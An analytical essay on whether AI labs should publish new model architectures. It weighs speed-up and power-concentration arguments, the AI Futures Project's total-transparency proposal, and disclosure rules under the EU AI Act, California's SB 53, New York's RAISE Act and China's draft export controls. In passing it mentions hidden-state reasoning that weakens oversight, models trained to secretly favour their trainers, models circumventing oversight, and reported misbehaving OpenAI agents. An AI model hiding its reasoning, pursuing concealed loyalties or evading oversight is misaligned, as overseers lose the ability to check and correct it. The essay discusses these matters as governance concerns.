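If a design would otherwise stay secret for six months, publishing it can bring another developer forward by at most six months. A typical improvement would bring a leading developer forward by about two months and a poorer one by up to six, because the poorer developer has no quick way to make up for an inefficient design. Both figures are upper limits, since a developer also needs data and engineers, as the slow copying of GPT-3 showed.

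A single paper therefore usually has a small effect, but routinely publishing every improvement would have a larger one because the gains compound. Whether faster progress is harmful also depends on what people would do with the time that slower progress would give them. A two-month delay helps if safety researchers or governments have work they can finish in that time.

An architecture that hides a model's reasoning makes the model harder to oversee. If a lab published the full recipe, other developers who used it would get the oversight problem as well as the efficiency. The lab could instead disclose how deep the hidden reasoning can go and withhold the recipe.

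### Power, hidden risks and what governments know

The main safety argument for publishing is that secrecy concentrates power. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects power to depend increasingly on who controls the best AI systems. A company that keeps a much better design secret could extend its lead until neither markets nor governments can check its power.

A published design would mainly help the few companies that can afford to use it at full scale. It could give a dominant lab several competitors, which would be a gain, but most people would still depend on a large company. Released weights spread control further. Artzi argues that a variety of models may also keep people from all coming to think the same way, and that models on people's own devices would slow the loss of privacy. But the largest open models need at least a server, and wide distribution gives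 criminals the same independence as everyone else.

A related worry is that a company or government could train a model to secretly favour the interests of whoever trained it. An architecture paper would do almost nothing to expose this, because two models with the same design can be trained to favour entirely different interests. Investigators would need training data, reward records and access to the model.

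Architecture matters more to the argument that secrecy hides risky design choices. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes how METR gathered information for its report on frontier risks. METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models could reason in hidden states instead of text, and all four said they did not use such architectures. But METR had to show that each question was clearly linked to the risk of misalignment. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a danger it hadn't already thought of.

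When the problems are unknown, questioning a lab without seeing its full design is like checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. For known problems, such as looped layers or hidden-state memory, a precise question and a verifiable answer would be enough. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers must not gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise their systems. A lab could meet that demand without giving competitors its full design.

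Secrecy also leaves governments writing rules for designs they don't know about. Labs can solve part of this problem by reporting confidentially to officials. The AI Futures Project objects that a small group of officials would then need technical advice, and the only experts with access to the same information would work for the companies being regulated. Publication would let academics and rival labs point out mistakes. Officials could also consult outside experts under confidentiality agreements, but they would still choose which experts saw the information.

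### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Its preferred version includes "total research transparency", under which companies would immediately publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. They would keep the weights, some of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information secret.

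Under the proposal, some data centres would only run approved models for customers, and separate ones would handle research and training. Operators of the research and training centres would record everything that people and AI systems do there. Anyone could request code, results or a model's chain of thought from these records, or pay to run experiments on unfinished models. The weights would be kept in a separate database that nobody, including the company's own researchers, could read directly.

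A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would help protect the weights. People would bid for this capacity, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left. At that rate, a file as large as Kimi K3's weights would take

$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^6 \text{ bytes per second}} = 1.56 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 18 days, even if nobody else used the connection. A technical paper of a few megabytes would take seconds. Limits of this kind can slow the theft of weights, but they can't keep a design secret.

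The group's main reason for publishing so much is that outsiders could examine the companies' safety arguments and help governments make better rules. It also thinks publication would weaken the race between labs. Many researchers want to keep models' reasoning readable, but each company has a reason to explore hidden-state reasoning in case a rival does so first. If all the companies could see each other's research, they would not need to investigate the technique as a precaution and could not expect a lasting advantage from it.

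This argument is only partly convincing. A lab with a more efficient design saves computation even if its rivals learn the design at once. If hidden-state reasoning worked very well, several companies might adopt it together, each seeing that the others had. Transparency would make this visible, but governments would still have to prohibit it. Plan A therefore includes joint regulation, and publication without such regulation may not bring the benefits the plan's supporters expect.

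The AI Futures Project also sets out the costs. Its largest concern is that published algorithms would help secret projects outside the agreement. It gives very rough guesses of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under different rules:

| Proposal | What leaves the research site | Estimated share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except weights and some data | 67% |
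| Filtered transparency | Partly redacted reports, and researchers who go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for approved data centres, but no researchers and no reports | 14% |

On these guesses, full publication leaks only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, because researchers would still carry ideas out in their heads. Preventing most leaks would mean keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their contact with anyone outside. The group says its members aren't security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are.

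It also predicts that leading companies and much of the US executive branch will dislike the plan, since publication would help competitors and foreign rivals. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they couldn't keep the results private. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering papers about Gemini makes this worry realistic, although under the plan outsiders could run many of the same tests.

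Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and hopes that evaluators working inside companies can achieve a lot.

A lab deciding how much to publish about one architecture can't create this system on its own. If it publishes its research while rivals keep theirs secret, it helps them and learns nothing from them. Publishing also wouldn't let either government verify what the other's companies are doing. The proposal is therefore better evidence about what an international agreement could achieve than about what a single company should do now.

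### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Axios noted that both companies stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of such models. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said this could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

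The two companies' positions differed. Amodei stressed that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. OpenAI, which has an open model, said it supported openness within a national framework but did not explain how the framework would work. Its spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness". OpenAI also warned about distillation, which the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, described as a form of intellectual property theft when Chinese companies do it.

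A rule against distillation concerns how a developer obtained its training data, while a rule against releasing dangerous weights concerns what people can do with the model. Supporters of open models fear that the government could use accusations of distillation to restrict models that developers trained independently. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

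Supporters of open models have interests of their own. Artzi points out that academics, including himself, need open models for their work, that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing them, and that NVIDIA benefits when many companies train and run models. He still considers the safety concerns valid. He also asks who will pay for training, because open models can't rely on donated labour as much as open-source software does.

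Amodei's self-interest is a reason to check his point about recall, but the point holds regardless, and Bengio and colleagues reached the same conclusion. To justify restricting an open model, governments would also need evidence that its release adds a serious danger beyond what existing models allow. The dispute was mostly about weights and distillation, so neither side's arguments settle whether a lab should publish a design.

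### What EU law requires of every provider

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires labs to document a model's architecture for regulators and to give a general description of it to companies that build on the model, but it does not require them to publish the architecture. These duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider, whether it offers a download or only an API.

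The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the main duties as they stood on 27 July 2026. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and for national authorities, who may request it;
- give information to "downstream providers", meaning companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
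- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Under Annex XI, the documentation for authorities must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the design specifications, the training methods, the reasons for important design choices and the computation used. Under Annex XII, downstream providers must receive "the architecture and number of parameters", but the annex doesn't require an explanation of the design choices.

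The Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply, turns these lists into a *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends a length for many answers and marks who may receive each answer.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words |
| Main design specifications and their rationale | About 100 words | About 100 words | No |
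| Training process and reasons for design choices | About 600 words | About 600 words | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |

The first row requires very little detail. The form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example answer, and a lab with a looped transformer could write that. It could also write "a mixture-of-experts transformer that runs some of its layers more than once per token", which fits easily within 20 words and would give customers much more information. The highest parameter range is "more than one trillion", so a lab would give the same answer for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters as for one with 20 trillion.

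A provider must respect intellectual property rights and trade secrets when it informs downstream companies, and authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of a request for information and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Downstream providers can ask for additional information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, and a signatory normally has 14 days to respond. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't require it.

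A lab can therefore comply with EU law and still keep a new architecture from its competitors. Showing the description to more people creates some risk of a leak, but 100 words on a model's design should reveal far less than the lab's researchers know.

### The open-source exemption and its limits

A provider doesn't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or downstream companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory, because open weights don't reveal what data a developer used.

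The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude licences that limit use to research, impose conditions once a product has many users, or require separate commercial agreements for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail this test because of its terms for large hosts, while DeepSeek's MIT licence should pass. Even a detailed paper doesn't qualify without the weights, and neither do downloadable weights without a usable description of the architecture.

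The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on at least 32 trillion tokens, which gives

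$$6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.4 \times 10^{24}$$

That is just below the threshold. But the Commission also counts later training and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, so the total could be above it. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in such estimates, so V4-Pro could fall on either side. V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴, is well below.

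A more efficient architecture can bring a model below a computation threshold without making it less dangerous. Suppose a model would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train with a standard design. With a compute multiplier of 1.25, a lab could train an equally capable model with 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below that level as a systemic risk, but it has to learn about the model's abilities first.

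The rules on modified models have a similar gap. A company that changes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. Subquadratic replaced the attention in an existing open model and trained it on about a trillion more tokens. If the original model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the additional training would be about 7% of that. A company could therefore install an undisclosed attention method and stay far below the indicative limit, although the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

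For most labs, the exemption is only a small incentive to publish. It saves a provider from filling in a form and, if the provider is outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. A company that would otherwise keep its weights secret is unlikely to release them just to avoid these tasks. The exemption matters more to small groups that planned an open release anyway and have few staff for paperwork.

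### The model report for the most advanced systems

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, including evaluating those models, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with these duties. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed the chapter would cover about five to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated the threshold.

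Companies that sign this chapter must send the AI Office a model report by the time they release the model. The report must describe the architecture at a high level and how it differs from the company's other models. It must also cover changes that could affect systemic risk more broadly. The code's examples include new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability, and chains of thought that are harder for people to read.

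These examples come close to the disclosures Redwood Research wants. A signatory that introduced an efficient looped design would have good reason to summarise it in the report. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late, but it must submit without delay an interim version that includes the information on such changes.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It can also obtain, on request, a detailed description of the architecture, which the company must keep for at least ten years. Signatories publish a public summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Constantin notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code, so the AI Office should know more than the public about GPT-6 Astra's design.

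The rules cover prototypes less well, because the model report is due when a company places a model on the market. The guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a lab uses only for research could fall outside this definition, although Redwood's proposed reports would cover it.

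A company that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies in another way. The Commission says such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. They don't have to follow the code's detailed rules on architecture, so the AI Office may need to ask them for the facts that signatories volunteer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules cover uses of AI, not the documentation of general-purpose models, and the Commission's text of Article 53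 shows no amendment.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office, so his date may come from the requests themselves.

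According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq doesn't describe a question specifically about architecture in either set, though the AI Office could still ask one. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and Article 92 lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

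The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. On 11 September, after reports of misbehaving OpenAI agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power is much weaker against open models than against API-only ones, because people have already downloaded the open models' weights.

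Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two channels that could help the AI Office check what it receives. Employees and contractors can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Downstream providers can complain if they suspect that a model's developer has broken its duties. An engineer who knew that a company had misdescribed a design could therefore report it. The article also quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year.

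### California and New York

The two best-known US state laws on frontier AI require companies to explain how they manage risk, but not how their models work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the demanding duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

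These larger companies must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and the types of output it can produce, and summarizes their risk assessments. SB 53 doesn't list architecture among the required items. It also lets companies redact trade secrets from these documents, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

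Disclosures required by SB 53 could still reveal some consequences of a new design. The framework must address risks from models circumventing oversight during internal use and cover the security of unreleased weights. A company that relies on reading chains of thought may therefore have to explain how it would handle a model whose reasoning is harder to read, though it could do so without saying whether the cause is looped layers, better pretraining or something else. Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, which could alert officials to a dangerous prototype even if they learn nothing about its architecture.

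New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Like SB 53, the law contains no specific duty to disclose a model's architecture.

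Other states may go further on testing. According to Axios, Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Such tests would give the public better evidence about risk than either existing law does, but would not necessarily make companies reveal their designs.

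### China's draft export controls

China's rules, by contrast, restrict what companies may send abroad. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover giving foreigners access to them through websites, apps or APIs.

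The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

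This exemption gives some Chinese labs a reason to publish. Suppose a lab wants a partner in Singapore to host its model, which uses a new attention method that is on the list. The lab needs a licence if the method is secret, and the licence may take months or never arrive. Publishing the method first avoids that delay. If the partnership would bring in $10 million a month in profit and the licence would take six months, the lab would lose $60 million by keeping the method secret. That is less than the roughly $100 million that secrecy was worth to the inventor in the earlier illustration, so the exemption alone wouldn't change that lab's decision, but it could in a closer case.

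To benefit fully from the exemption, a lab that exports a whole system would have to publish every restricted part. If it described the attention method but kept a restricted training technique secret, it would presumably still need a licence to export the technique. The exemption may therefore encourage labs to write more detailed papers than they otherwise would. It gives little incentive to a company that serves foreign customers only through an API in China, because the draft does not restrict such access.

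The incentive also depends on whether labs need approval to publish. The offer of simplified licensing suggests that some open-source releases could need it. If a lab must obtain a licence before it first publishes a restricted design, it can't avoid the controls by posting a paper. Otherwise, a policy meant to keep sensitive technology in China would reward labs for giving it to everyone, including foreign competitors. The final rules may settle this.

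### Which internals the rules reach

Of the rules in the table, only the EU's ask specifically about architecture, and they send most of the answers to regulators.

| Rule | Who must disclose | Which internals | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models, unless the open-source exemption applies | Architecture, parameters, design choices, training process and computation | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
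| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | The same providers | Architecture in general terms, parameters and some information on data | Companies that build on the model |
| EU AI Act, training summary | All providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | A summary of the training content | The public |
| EU open-source exemption | Providers that choose to use it, for models without systemic risk | Weights, architecture and information on use | The public |
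| EU code of practice, model report | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | High-level architecture, important new designs and less readable reasoning | AI Office, normally by release |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million | No specific duty on architecture; risk frameworks and assessments | The public and the state |
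| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No specific duty on architecture; safety protocols and incidents | The public and the state |
| China's draft export controls | Exporters of 23 listed AI technologies | No duty to publish; exports need a licence unless the technology is already public | Chinese authorities |
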